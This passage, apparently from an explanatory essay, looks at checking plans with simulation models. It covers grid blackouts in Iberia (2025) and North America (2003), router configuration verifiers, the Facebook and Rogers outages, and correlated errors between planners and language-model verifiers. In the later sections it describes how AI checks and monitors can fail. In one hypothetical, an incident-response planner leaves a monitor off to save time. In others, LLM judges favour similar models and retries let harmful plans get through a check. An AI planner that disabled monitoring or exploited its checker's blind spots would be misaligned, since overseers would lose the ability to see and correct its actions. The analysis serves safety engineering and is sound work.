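Red Eléctrica received no data from solar installations below one megawatt, many of them on rooftops. Between the second oscillation and the collapse, it detected an unexplained rise of about 845 megawatts in the demand it could measure, and attributed nearly 700 of them to small installations that had stopped generating or reduced their output. Data that the panel later obtained from two solar inverter manufacturers showed that rooftop systems were tripping as the voltage rose.

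A model can include voltage but leave out the part of the network where it is too high, as the first large disconnection shows. When the transformer in Granada tripped, the 400-kilovolt grid next to it was below 418 kilovolts, within the Spanish limit of 435. The excessive voltage was on the other side of the transformer, in the 220-kilovolt network where several solar and wind farms pooled their output. Transformers can correct the voltage by adjusting their ratio, but EPRI gives a typical delay of 10 to 60 seconds before the first adjustment, and in places the voltage was rising by more than 15 kilovolts in 30 seconds. The panel also found that some plants had set their protection to disconnect at lower voltages than the rules allowed. To predict the trip, a simulation would have needed to include the private network behind the transformer, the adjustment delay and the plants' protection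 settings.

Red Eléctrica argues that the blackout went far beyond what N-1 analysis covers, and counts the failures up to N-12. That is true of the number of components lost, but N-1 analysis assumes that failures are independent. Many of these had a common cause, because each disconnection raised the voltage for the next generator. A single failure can cause a blackout if it sets off others. An N-1 study would have found this only if it had simulated what the protection equipment did after the first loss.

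Brazil's grid operator had a similar problem with model accuracy in August 2023. The models of solar and wind generators in its real-time tools did not match the equipment, and the operator did not know about the risk until a single 500-kilovolt line tripped and about 30 million people lost power, according to EPRI.

### Keeping enough capacity to correct a mistake

To lower a rising voltage, a grid operator needs reactors that are still switched off or generators that can absorb more reactive power than they currently do. Both reserves are oversight variables. A DC planner doesn't represent them, but an AC model does, since it calculates how far each generator is from its reactive limit.

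Here the check can detect damage to people's ability to correct the system, but only if the specification protects that ability. Spain's published rules apparently didn't. EPRI found no requirement in them for reactive power reserves and no limit on rapid voltage changes. The rules did limit voltage itself, but they allowed up to 435 kilovolts on the main grid, compared with 420 in neighbouring countries. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they entered service, so a plan could meet the voltage limit and still leave the operator almost no margin before generators began to disconnect.

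The reserve must also be available quickly enough. According to ENTSO-E, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. The rest could have absorbed more reactive power, but staff had to switch the reactors by hand and had no time to do so. The operator had also asked for another gas plant in the south, but the fastest one available needed an hour and a half to start. A model that counts megawatts and reactors would show both as available, even though neither could be used in time when the voltage was rising by 15 kilovolts in a minute. The checking model therefore needs to include how long each correction takes, and the simulation has to compare that with how fast the problem develops.

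Under the official scale for grid incidents, high voltage counts as a violation only after 30 seconds, but the voltage in Spain was above 1.1 times its nominal value for 16 seconds, according to the final report's text as reprinted in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026). Under a specification that copied this definition, there would have been no voltage violation in the seconds before the blackout.

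Large voltage swings before the blackout were a warning. On 22 April, voltages in the southwest rose by around 20 kilovolts in less than two minutes and passed 440 kilovolts at some points, and customers connected to the transmission grid lost power. A comparable drop followed two days later. If the operator's simulations had not predicted these swings, comparing the simulations with the measurements would have exposed an error in the model before the blackout. It is unclear from the investigation reports that EPRI reviewed whether anyone made this comparison.

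In June 2025, the Spanish regulator CNMC changed the rules through its *Resolución por la que se modifican los procedimientos de operación* (2025), which creates a voltage-control service that lets more generators respond to voltage. The panel also recommends switching shunt reactors automatically and adopting the 420-kilovolt limit used elsewhere in Europe. The new service and automatic switching would make corrections faster, and corrections would start earlier under the 420-kilovolt limit.

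### When the check stopped running in 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The operators had a suitable checking model, but it was out of action for most of the afternoon. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed the events in its 2004 final report.

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was responsible for monitoring the grid in Ohio and several neighbouring states. It used a state estimator, a program that combines thousands of meter readings into one consistent picture of the grid. A second program then ran N-1 analysis on that picture. Both were supposed to run automatically every few minutes.

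Shortly after noon, the state estimator's results stopped matching the measurements because a line in Indiana had tripped and the model still showed it in service. An analyst turned off the automatic trigger to find the fault, corrected the line's status and got a good result at about 13:00. He then went to lunch without turning the trigger back on. Colleagues noticed at about 14:40, but the estimator failed again because another line had tripped at 14:02 and the model still showed that one in service too. The two programs were back in full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the uncontrolled cascade began.

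A single wrong entry for one line was enough to stop the check each time. At least the mismatch made the error obvious. A slightly different error might have produced a plausible but outdated picture of the grid, which would have passed the N-1 analysis. The greater weakness was that nothing happened when the results stopped coming. Rover operators can wait until their simulator works again, but a grid keeps running while the check is down. The lack of a recent result should therefore count as a failed check and set off its own alarm.

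FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, was closest to the problem and had also lost its alarms. The software that alerted its operators when a line tripped or a reading went out of range had stalled at 14:14 without any warning, and the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility telephoned about a line between the two companies that had briefly tripped, but FirstEnergy's staff had no alarm to confirm it.

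Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut down. They were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their rated load, so a simulation that compared flows with ratings would have shown each line as acceptable until it failed. The ratings were valid only if the utility had cut the trees back. But after the first line failed, an N-1 analysis with current data could have warned operators about the next ones. The task force concluded that the blackout would probably not have spread if FirstEnergy had disconnected 1,500 megawatts of customers around Cleveland and Akron before the cascade began. Its operators had the authority to do this but didn't know they needed to.

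MISO's programs could not have shown that FirstEnergy's alarms were down, even with perfect data, because an AC model represents lines, transformers and generators, but not the software and servers that the operators depended on.

Such models also omit communications equipment, although a bad dispatch can disable it by causing a blackout. After the collapse in Spain and Portugal, the telephone systems of several local distributors and power stations failed, which slowed the restoration of supply. The panel recommends that grid operators and key generators have voice links and telemetry that work for at least 24 hours without the public telephone network or grid power.

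## Checking network changes that can lock operators out

Engineers usually reconfigure routers remotely, often over the same network they are changing. A wrong command can therefore cut the connection they need to undo it, much as a bad upload can cut controllers' radio link to a spacecraft. Unlike spacecraft controllers, network engineers can drive to the equipment, but that takes hours, and millions of people may be without service in the meantime.

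According to *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification* (Krentsel, Ye and colleagues, 2025), networks are particularly vulnerable when operators change their configurations, the files of commands that tell each router what to do. The private network that joins Alibaba's data centres, described in NetVerify's *The Practice of Network Verification in Alibaba Global WAN*, has on the order of 100 routers, 1,000 links and 1,000 lines of configuration per router, or roughly 100,000 lines of commands in all.

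### Verification and emulation

Each router builds its forwarding table from its own configuration and from messages its neighbours send about which destinations they can reach. Changing one line of a router's configuration can therefore alter the tables of other routers, which makes the effect of a change hard to predict by reading it.

A configuration verifier makes the prediction in an abstract model. Batfish, a tool first presented in 2015, reads the configuration files, calculates the tables the routers should build, and checks them against a rule such as "the payment servers can reach the database". It considers every possible packet instead of a sample, so it either finds one that breaks the rule or proves that none exists in the model.

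Alibaba's verifier, Hoyan, works on the same principle. *Accuracy, Scalability, Coverage* (2020) presents it as the first reported large-scale use of configuration verification on a global network, where it had run for more than two years and checked all critical updates. The main threat to its accuracy was that routers from different manufacturers behave differently under equivalent configurations. Hoyan looks for errors in its device models so that operators can correct them. Its accuracy came close to 100% after operators fixed on the order of ten such differences. In 2019 it reduced the failure rate of updates by more than half.

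Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *New Evolution of Hoyan*, report on the order of 100 verification requests a week and ten prevented incidents a year, or very roughly one prevented incident for every 500 requests. They also say that Hoyan helped reduce the share of network incidents caused by misconfiguration from 56% to 5%. If the number of incidents from other causes stayed constant, misconfiguration incidents fell from 56 to about two for every 44 incidents from other causes. Other changes may have contributed to that drop, and the drop was smaller if other kinds of incident became more common.

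A verifier relies on a model of how router software behaves, while an emulator runs the software itself. Microsoft's *Eliminating network downtime* describes CrystalNet, which the company presented in 2017, as a copy of its cloud network built from virtual machines. These run the real software and configurations and are connected in the same way as the production network, so engineers can try a planned change there first. Data Center Knowledge reports that Microsoft used CrystalNet to test its tools and scripts for moving data centres to new regional networks, and found more than 50 bugs, several of which could have caused an outage. CrystalNet also exposed crashes in Microsoft's own switch software that tests of individual components and a small test network had missed. The crashes occurred after connections between routers had repeatedly dropped and returned.

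The two methods detect different faults:

| Fault | Verification in a model | Emulation with real router software |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong filter cuts off a destination | Detects it for any packet that a rule covers | Detects it if a test tries that destination |
| The change is safe unless a certain link fails | Some verifiers can consider many failures at once | Detects it only if engineers simulate that failure |
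| The manufacturer's software has a bug | Misses it unless someone has added it to the model | Can detect it by running the software |
| A link receives more traffic than it can carry | Misses it if the tool checks only reachability | Usually misses it, because the copy carries little traffic |
| A forwarding chip is faulty | Misses it | Misses it, because virtual machines have no such chip |

In *Reasoning about Network Traffic Load Property at Production Scale*, Li, Ye and colleagues class Batfish and Hoyan among tools that find reachability errors. They built another tool at Alibaba to find overloaded links. An operator can use several checks, each of which catches some faults that the others miss.

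Emulating an entire network is expensive, so engineers may copy only part of it and must choose where to set the boundary. *Crescent* (Gao, Abhashkumar and colleagues, 2024) describes an emulator built for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and reports that an analysis of the company's past incidents showed a safe boundary was difficult to identify. If the boundary leaves out the servers through which engineers log in, the emulator cannot show that a change would lock them out, even if every router inside the boundary behaves exactly like the real one.

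### Facebook, October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp became unreachable for about seven hours. Facebook (2021) reported the next day that the fault began in its backbone, the fibre-optic network that connects its data centres. During routine maintenance, staff issued a command to assess the backbone's available capacity, but it took down every connection in the backbone. Facebook had an audit tool to stop such commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

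The company has not said what the command was or what the bug did. When Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked about the audit tool, a Facebook spokesman said there was nothing to add, so it is unclear whether the tool predicted the effects of commands or only compared them with a list of forbidden ones. Either way, a working check of customer traffic would have been enough to reject this command, without a rule about engineers' access, because the command disconnected every data centre.

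The loss of the backbone then triggered a safeguard. Facebook's smaller sites house its name servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numeric addresses. Each site advertises to the rest of the internet how to reach its name servers, and withdraws the advertisement if it loses contact with the data centres. The safeguard is sensible when only one site has a bad connection, because users can go to another. With the backbone down, all the sites withdrew their advertisements at once, and the name servers became unreachable although they were still working.

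Engineers could not reach the data centres in the usual way because the networks there were down. Many of the internal tools they used to investigate outages had also stopped working because they depended on the name servers. Facebook's out-of-band access, a separate route to the equipment for use when the main one fails, was down as well, and the company did not say why in its account.

The company sent engineers to the data centres, but strict security slowed their entry and the routers were hard to modify even by hand. Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* reports that employees were also locked out of their offices because the security login ran on Facebook's own systems, though Facebook's account does not mention this.

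Once the backbone was back, engineers still had to restore services gradually. Power use had fallen by tens of megawatts at individual data centres, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. The restoration went well. Engineers had practised it in drills that took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, though they had never held a drill that took down the entire backbone.

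### Rogers, July 2022

Rogers, one of Canada's largest telephone and internet companies, lost its whole network nine months later. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent report for the Canadian telecommunications regulator (CRTC), traces the outage to a deleted filter.

Rogers's distribution routers held the long list of routes to destinations across the internet. A filter restricted which of these routes they passed on to the core routers, which carried all the company's mobile and fixed-line data. At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July 2022, staff tidying up configuration files deleted the filter from a distribution router, which began passing on the full list. Within two minutes the core started to fail, and by 4:58 the core routers had run out of memory and stopped processing traffic. More than 12 million customers lost service, and the outage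 lasted about 26 hours.

Xona Partners conclude that limiting how many routes a core router would accept could have prevented the Rogers failure. Such a limit works even if nobody predicts which change will cause a flood of routes.

A verifier that checked only reachability might well have approved deleting the filter. Without the filter, the core routers would have received more routes than before, and a model that gave them unlimited memory would have shown them still forwarding traffic to every destination. An emulator could have shown the crash only if engineers had loaded the full list of internet routes and given the emulated routers realistic memory limits. Laboratory tests need the same realism, which is why Xona Partners recommend that test equipment and scenarios accurately reflect the production network.

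Rogers did not test the change in a laboratory. The deletion was part of the sixth of seven phases in an upgrade. Rogers had rated the first change "High" risk and later ones "Medium", but its risk algorithm lowered the rating to "Low" for this one because earlier changes had succeeded. That rating exempted the change from laboratory tests, closer scrutiny and approval by more senior staff. An audit of the configuration failed to flag the deletion.

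When a risk rating decides whether to run a check, the rating is part of the safeguard. The success of an earlier phase is evidence about a later one only if both could fail in the same way. Five successful changes to other settings were little evidence of what would happen when staff deleted this filter. Xona Partners consider any change to how routes pass into a core network high-risk, regardless of how earlier changes went.

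Rogers' network for managing its equipment remotely ran over the core that had just crashed. The network operations centre had no backup connection from another company. Most staff used Rogers phones and internet at home, so managers struggled to assemble a response team. Nearly five hours after the outage began, the company was sending staff at remote sites SIM cards from its competitors so they could talk to each other.

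Engineers could not at first read the failed routers' error logs, and they took about 14 hours to find the cause. Rogers had made several changes that night, so the engineers also had to guess which one to reverse. They started with the wrong one and focused on the core routers, which had crashed, rather than the distribution routers, which were causing the crash.

### What a model would need to show a lockout

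In both outages, the failure that cut off customers also cut off the people trying to repair it. The operators judged changes by their effect on traffic and relied on the equipment that carried that traffic for their own access. The effect on traffic was reason enough to reject these two changes, but other changes can lock out the operators while leaving every customer connected.

Suppose a planner has to shorten the filters on 40 routers, and its model counts how many customer packets each rule has let through in the past 90 days. One rule lets the operations centre log in to the routers. No customer packet uses it, so the planner's model shows no harm in deleting it, as with the log server in the data-centre example. The planner deletes the rule from all 40 routers, and the last line of each filter, which blocks everything not explicitly allowed, now blocks the operators. A verifier might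 test 10,000 pairs of customer locations and find them all connected without detecting the lockout.

Forty more queries would expose the problem. For each router, the verifier would check whether a packet from the operations centre can reach the login port and whether the reply can get back. Tools such as Batfish can answer these queries because logins are network traffic. The operators only have to add the operations centre and the login addresses to the model and write the rule.

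This covers a lockout caused directly by a filter, but logging in usually requires more than a path for packets. An engineer at home may need a working internet connection, a gateway into the company network, a name server to find the router's address, and another server to check the password. The name servers were a weak point at Facebook, as was the engineers' own phone and internet service at Rogers. A model of the routers alone contains neither dependency. To meet the first and second conditions for detection, the checking model has to include everything between the engineer and the router, with the correct dependencies.

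Even with these additions, the 40 queries only test access in the network that the change is supposed to produce. The Rogers change could pass them in a model without memory limits, because the model would still show every path. Operators need access most when the prediction is wrong, so the check should also test access after the change has failed. Since nobody can list every way it might fail, a cautious approach is to delete the entire production network from the model and repeat the queries.

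If Rogers had run this test before the outage, any planned change would have failed because the company's management network depended on the core. Such a failure shows a fault in the network's design, not whether a particular plan is safe. Every proposed change would keep failing until the operators had another way in.

### Building a separate way in

After the outage, Rogers built a management network with its own core, separate from the one that carries customers' data. It also bought connections from other companies to reach its operations centre and other important sites. According to the CRTC's *General Information* file on the outage, Rogers stated in July 2025 that it had carried out all the measures Xona Partners recommended.

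A better simulation catches more bad changes, while separate access shortens the outages that still happen, including those from hardware faults or attacks that no check of a planned change would cover. Halving the length of each outage reduces the expected hours of lost service as much as catching half of the bad changes that the simulation currently misses.

Faster diagnosis could have shortened the Rogers outage considerably. The first customers regained service at 8:32 in the evening, 15 hours and 49 minutes after staff deleted the filter and less than two hours after engineers found the cause. If engineers had found the cause within two hours and the repair had taken as long as it actually did, those customers would have been back before nine in the morning. Remote access might not have saved all of that time, because engineers would still have had to work out which of the night's changes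 was responsible.

Facebook's experience shows that a second route is not enough. Its out-of-band access may have depended on something that failed along with the backbone, or had an unrelated fault. A network diagram might not show either problem. The best test is to disconnect the main network in a controlled drill and see whether engineers can still log in. Rogers had also held drills before its outage, but they had not revealed the missing backup connections. Xona Partners now recommends going beyond "tabletop" exercises, in which staff only talk through a scenario.

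A separate management network costs money and gives attackers another possible entry point. Xona Partners expect it to be easier to secure than a shared network, because customers normally cannot reach it. Facebook defends the physical security that slowed its engineers, arguing that better day-to-day protection is worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. The same argument could justify strict controls on a management network, provided those controls still work when everything else is down.

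Automatic rollback protects against lockouts with less effort. An engineer makes a change and has to confirm it before a timer runs out. If the change has cut the engineer off, no confirmation arrives and the router restores its previous configuration. This tests access on the real network, without a model.

Rogers had not set up automatic rollback on either kind of router, and Xona Partners considers it unclear whether rollback would have helped on the distribution routers. Automatic rollback works only if the harm appears before the engineer confirms the change. The core began to fail within two minutes, but a fault like the one on Mars Global Surveyor, which stayed hidden for five months, would still be hidden when any practical rollback timer expired.

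### Testing responses to a cyberattack in a replica

Operators also have to change networks during an attack, when they have less time to check the changes. In *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, Gao, Li and Hammar (2026) have a language model propose the commands and try them in an emulated copy of the network.

Their system plans at two levels. The upper level decides which server to repair next by simulating how the attack might spread under different repair orders. The simulation uses a graph in which each link carries the probability that the attacker can get from one server to another. The researchers estimate those probabilities by repeatedly trying the suspected attack techniques in the replica.

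At the lower level, a 14-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned on examples from a set of 68,000 incidents, suggests several possible next commands for the chosen server. For each suggestion, the model writes several complete recovery sequences that begin with it. The planner gets the execution time of every command from the replica and picks the suggestion whose sequences have the lowest average total time. It treats a command that fails verification in the replica as taking infinitely long, so one failure in any sequence rules out the suggestion.

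A server counts as recovered once the defenders have contained the attack, assessed it, preserved the evidence, removed the attacker, fixed the weaknesses and restored service. Gao and colleagues tested the system on three attacks against a network of five servers, with 50 runs of each method. It fully recovered the network in around 90% of runs. Four much larger general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, stayed below 75% even though the researchers gave them the same repair order. The system's commands also took 15.1% less time to execute on average, but this figure leaves out planning, running the language model and verifying commands, all of which defenders would have to wait for during a real attack.

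Two other systems designed for incident response recovered the network in 50% to 65% of runs. One of them planned ahead with a language model but did not verify commands in the replica, so the gap suggests that verification helps. But the researchers also ran the whole evaluation in the replica, where a command that had already passed verification was likely to work. The results therefore don't show how often an approved command would fail on a live network.

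The replica includes the defenders' monitoring. A gateway between the servers and the part of the network the attack comes from runs both Snort, which inspects traffic and raises alerts, and the firewall that defenders use to block an attacker. The replica could therefore show that a response disables the monitoring, which satisfies the first condition for detection.

However, the planner's cost function has no penalty for losing the monitor. Suppose a response restarts the gateway and restores the routing and the firewall, but not Snort. The commands execute correctly, customers can use the servers again, and all six stages can be complete. The evidence stage protects records of the past attack, but no stage requires that defenders be able to see the next one. If restarting Snort takes a few extra seconds, the planner can lower its cost by leaving it out. Gao and colleagues don't report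 such a response.

A silent monitor could also mislead the planner. After each action, the language model estimates how far recovery has progressed, partly from the alerts. If Snort is down, the lack of alerts may look like successful containment, much like the silent alarms at FirstEnergy in 2003.

One remedy would be to follow each command in the replica with a harmless packet that Snort should flag, and to assign the command infinite cost if no alert reaches the defenders. After carrying out the response on the live network, the defenders could send the same packet there to check whether the real monitor still works.

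## When the second model shares the first one's errors

A second model can catch the first one's errors only where it doesn't share them. Aircraft and railway engineers faced this problem decades ago when guarding against bugs in critical software. They had separate teams write several programs for the same job, ran them side by side, and settled disagreements with a vote or a safe default. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, for example, signals turned red if two programs gave different results.

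N-version programming relies on separately written programs failing independently. If each of two programs fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a large test of this assumption. Students at a university in Virginia and another in California wrote 27 programs from a single specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and produced 241 yes-or-no results in the process. Any difference from the results of a well-tested reference program counted as a failure. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the main experiment, in which all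 27 ran on the same million inputs.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, more than one program would have failed on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

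Some pairs were much worse than average. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs and one California program on 936, so by chance alone they would be expected to share less than one failure. They shared all 323 of the Virginia program's failures, so the California program would have been wrong every time it was needed as a backup.

Some programmers had made the same mistake in testing whether three points lay on a line. They checked the angle at one of the points but allowed for only one of the two values (0 and 180 degrees) that would show this. Other shared mistakes did little harm. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is unsafe when a computer rounds its numbers, but this led to joint failures on only eight inputs. Knight and Leveson later found that seemingly unrelated faults, in different parts of the programs, could also cause joint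 failures. Reading two programs for common bugs is therefore a poor way to measure their independence, and someone has to run them and count the joint failures instead.

### Why separate programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain joint failures without assuming that anyone copied anything. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs people might write for a job that would fail on input x. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

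P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the joint failure rate we would expect if the two models failed independently. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if all inputs are equally hard.

Suppose two programs each fail on 1% of inputs, and all their failures fall within the hardest tenth, where each independently fails 10% of the time. Both then fail on 1% of the hard inputs, or 0.1% of all inputs, which is ten times the 0.01% that would be expected if their failures were independent across all inputs. If the first program fails, the input must be a hard one, so the second program's chance of failing is 10% instead of 1%.

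Adding more programs helps less than it would if their failures were independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's numerical examples, programs fail on two inputs in 10,000 on average, and engineers want a majority vote that fails less than once in a billion. They would need five programs if failures were independent, but they need 17 because some inputs are harder than others. If more than half of all programmers would get an input wrong, extra programs make the vote on that input more likely to be wrong.

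The same formula applies to things that model builders usually leave out. Suppose one plan in 1,000 shuts down the logging system, and nine out of ten teams building simulators don't include logging. A typical simulator then misses this problem in only 0.09% of plans, which looks excellent. But two separately built simulators both miss it in 0.081% of plans, a thousand times the rate if their errors were independent. The second simulator catches only one in ten of the shutdowns the first one misses.

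Designers can do better because they don't have to pick the second model at random. If the two models have different weak spots, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which can be negative. In the example with the hard tenth of inputs, two programs whose hard tenths don't overlap never fail together. To choose such a second model, designers need to know where the planning model is weak. For example, a planner whose grid model leaves out voltage needs a check that models voltage especially well.

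### Objections and a repeat with AI programmers

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment. They objected that its programmers were students, that 200 tests were too few, that the problem was small, and that UCLA's own experiment had found almost no identical faults.

Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their critics had also used students, and a participant with more than ten years of professional experience had written a program that failed on the same inputs as the program of a student with none. The 200 tests were only an entry requirement, applied after the programmers had done their own testing. UCLA's program was longer but still small by industrial standards, and UCLA had counted identical faults instead of failures on the same input.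 A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later ran the statistical test on 20 other programs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Knight and Leveson counted a joint failure even when the programs gave different wrong answers. A critic objected that a vote would then produce no answer instead of a wrong one. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has failed, as it would have in an aircraft that needs continuous control. The objection matters more for checking plans because a planner can often wait, so a disagreement between two models can safely stop the plan. This helps only if people compare the models' detailed predictions. If each model just returns "accept" or "reject", two models that are wrong about a harmful plan always agree.

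In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. Of these, 27 never failed in a million further tests. The other 21 produced 429 joint failures, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Switching to another company's agent often made no difference. Among the 158 pairs of programs from different coding agents for which a correlation could be calculated, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

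Most of these shared failures came from a mistake in geometry. Under the specification, the programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far too large. For example, if two points are 2 units apart and the third lies 0.1 units from their midpoint, a circle of radius 1 contains all three, but the circle passing through them has a radius of about 5.

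Ron and colleagues also tested majority voting in every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they regard as strong evidence that voting is useful. Most of that gain came from outvoting one program that caused more than half of all the failures. The chance of picking one with any failures fell only from 44% for single programs to 32% for groups, because so many programs shared the circle error.

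### Language models that make the same mistakes

If language models write or run both the planner and the check, their errors may be correlated even when the models come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

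Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But a check still fails if it accepts the same plausible wrong answer as the planner. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more of their errors in common, even after accounting for company and architecture. Upgrading the checking model can therefore reduce its errors overall while making the remaining ones more like the planner's.

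Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without access to the correct answers. They measured the similarity of two models as (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement), where expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. After controlling for the accuracy of the judged model, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge rated a smaller model from its own family 71% correct and a competitor 67%, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller model scored 41% and the competitor 51%.

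These models are now several generations old, but newer work suggests the same thing. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models answered questions about medical images, and then each judged a set of wrong answers from all six. The judges worked in a fresh context and didn't know which model had written an answer. They were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was. So hiding which model wrote an answer isn't enough to make a model good at checking its own work.

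Asking a model to check several times has a similar limit. Suppose it always accepts 10% of the planner's errors and accepts each of the others with probability 0.1. One check lets through 19% of errors. Four checks would let through only 0.13% if the verdicts were independent, but they let through about 10%, and further checks cannot bring the figure below 10%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses this problem and concludes that designers must test a verifier on errors made by the system it will check. A verifier can find random errors very well and still miss the ones this system tends to make.

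Combining verifiers with different blind spots helps more. In a simulation in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), requiring four such verifiers to agree reduced the blind-spot rate from 0.76 to 0.40. The rate would have fallen to about 0.24 if independent blind spots were the only source of error, but the verifiers also made occasional errors elsewhere. The persistent error rate fell from 0.25 to 0.14, but this took four times as many verifier calls. Checking a random 40% of items against the correct answers reduced it only to 0.22, because most of those checks fell where the verifier already worked well. The simulation assumes that blind spots exist, so it shows how the mechanism works but not how large the effect is in real models.

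The rarer the failures, the harder it is to measure whether the two models fail independently. People usually interpret American aviation rules as allowing a critical system at most one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such rates. A check that misses one harmful plan in 20 is much easier to test, because designers can collect a few hundred harmful plans that the planner proposed and count how many the checking model accepts.

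### How search weakens a check

Knight and Leveson drew their inputs at random, but a planner's proposals come from a search. Suppose a check passes 5% of harmful plans and all harmless ones. If a fraction h of the proposals is harmful, the harmful fraction of accepted plans is 0.05h / (0.05h + 1 − h). The table shows this fraction for that check and for one that passes half of all harmful plans.

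| Harmful share of proposals | Proposals rejected (check misses 5%) | Harmful share of accepted plans (check misses 5%) | Harmful share of accepted plans (check misses 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 0.55% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 4.8% | 33% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 31% | 82% |

With the same check, 0.55% of the plans that pass are harmful for one planner and 31% for another. A planner can be in the bottom row without being designed to do harm. In the data-centre example, nearly every proposal will switch off the log server if that is the easiest way to save power.

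The last column matters when the two models share errors. A checking model that misses 5% of harmful plans of all kinds can miss far more of the harmful plans that this planner proposes. Because of the optimizer's curse, the planner tends to pick plans that its own model overrates. If the checking model overrates the same plans, its miss rate on them might well be 50%.

Retries increase the risk if the planner proposes only harmful plans. If each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% after 14 attempts and 90% after 45. A planner that learns why each plan failed may need fewer attempts. Resubmitting an identical plan to a simulator that always gives the same answer does not improve its chance of passing. If only 10% of proposals are harmful, the first plan to pass will probably be harmless, and the chance that it is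 harmful stays at about 0.55% however many rejections come before it.

Operators can limit the number of attempts. With three attempts, a planner that proposes only harmful plans gets one approved 14% of the time. Operators can also watch the rejection rate, which rises from 9.5% to 85.5% as the harmful share of proposals goes from 10% to 90%. A sudden increase would warn them that something had changed, even if they didn't know of any harmful plan that had passed. But this warning depends on the check catching most harmful plans. If both models leave out logging, the planner can switch off the log server every night and the check will never reject the plan.

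### Planners that write or revise the checking model

In some systems from 2026, the planner helps write the model used to check its plans. *D-World* (Wen and Wang, 2026) describes a two-armed robot controlled by language-model agents. One agent looks at the scene through the robot's cameras and writes a digital twin of it as a program. Another plans the robot's movements in that twin. After each short movement, the planning agent compares the robot's measurements with the twin's prediction and revises the twin, for example by changing the friction or dimensions of an object. Software then simulates the next movement in the revised twin, and the robot carries it out only if the simulated movement stays within the robot's limits and has the expected outcome.

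The planning agent writes those expectations itself, so it supplies much of the specification as well as choosing the plan and adjusting the checking model. The simulation can catch a movement that doesn't do what the agent intended, but it can't catch an error in the twin, because the agent used the same twin to plan the movement.

Measurements from the real robot provide a more independent check. Before accepting a change to the twin's parameters, the software replays the robot's latest movement in the revised twin. It rejects the change if any measured error gets noticeably worse. In one test, a revision reduced the error in the predicted depth of a slice of bread from 22.4 to 1.5 millimetres.

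The replay covers only the latest movement. Suppose the robot has just moved a towel and the planning agent raises its estimate of a mug's friction. Since the robot didn't touch the mug, the replay shows no difference and the software accepts the change. It may then approve a grip that is too weak, and the error shows when the mug slips. Wen and Wang don't report such a case, and on a kitchen table the damage would be small. The twin has no entry for the operator's stop command, so a plan that interfered with that command would also pass.

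The game-playing agent in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* writes its entire world model in Python. The researchers supply a separate verifier that tests whether the model reproduces everything the agent has observed so far. Using this method, the agent solved 15 of 25 public games when it ran on GPT-5.5. However, a model can reproduce 50 recorded moves perfectly and still be wrong about a move the agent has never tried. The agent discovers the error when the real screen differs from its prediction, and in a game it usually loses only one move. By contrast, when Viking's controllers sent their new battery settings, the first sign of an error was that the lander stopped responding.

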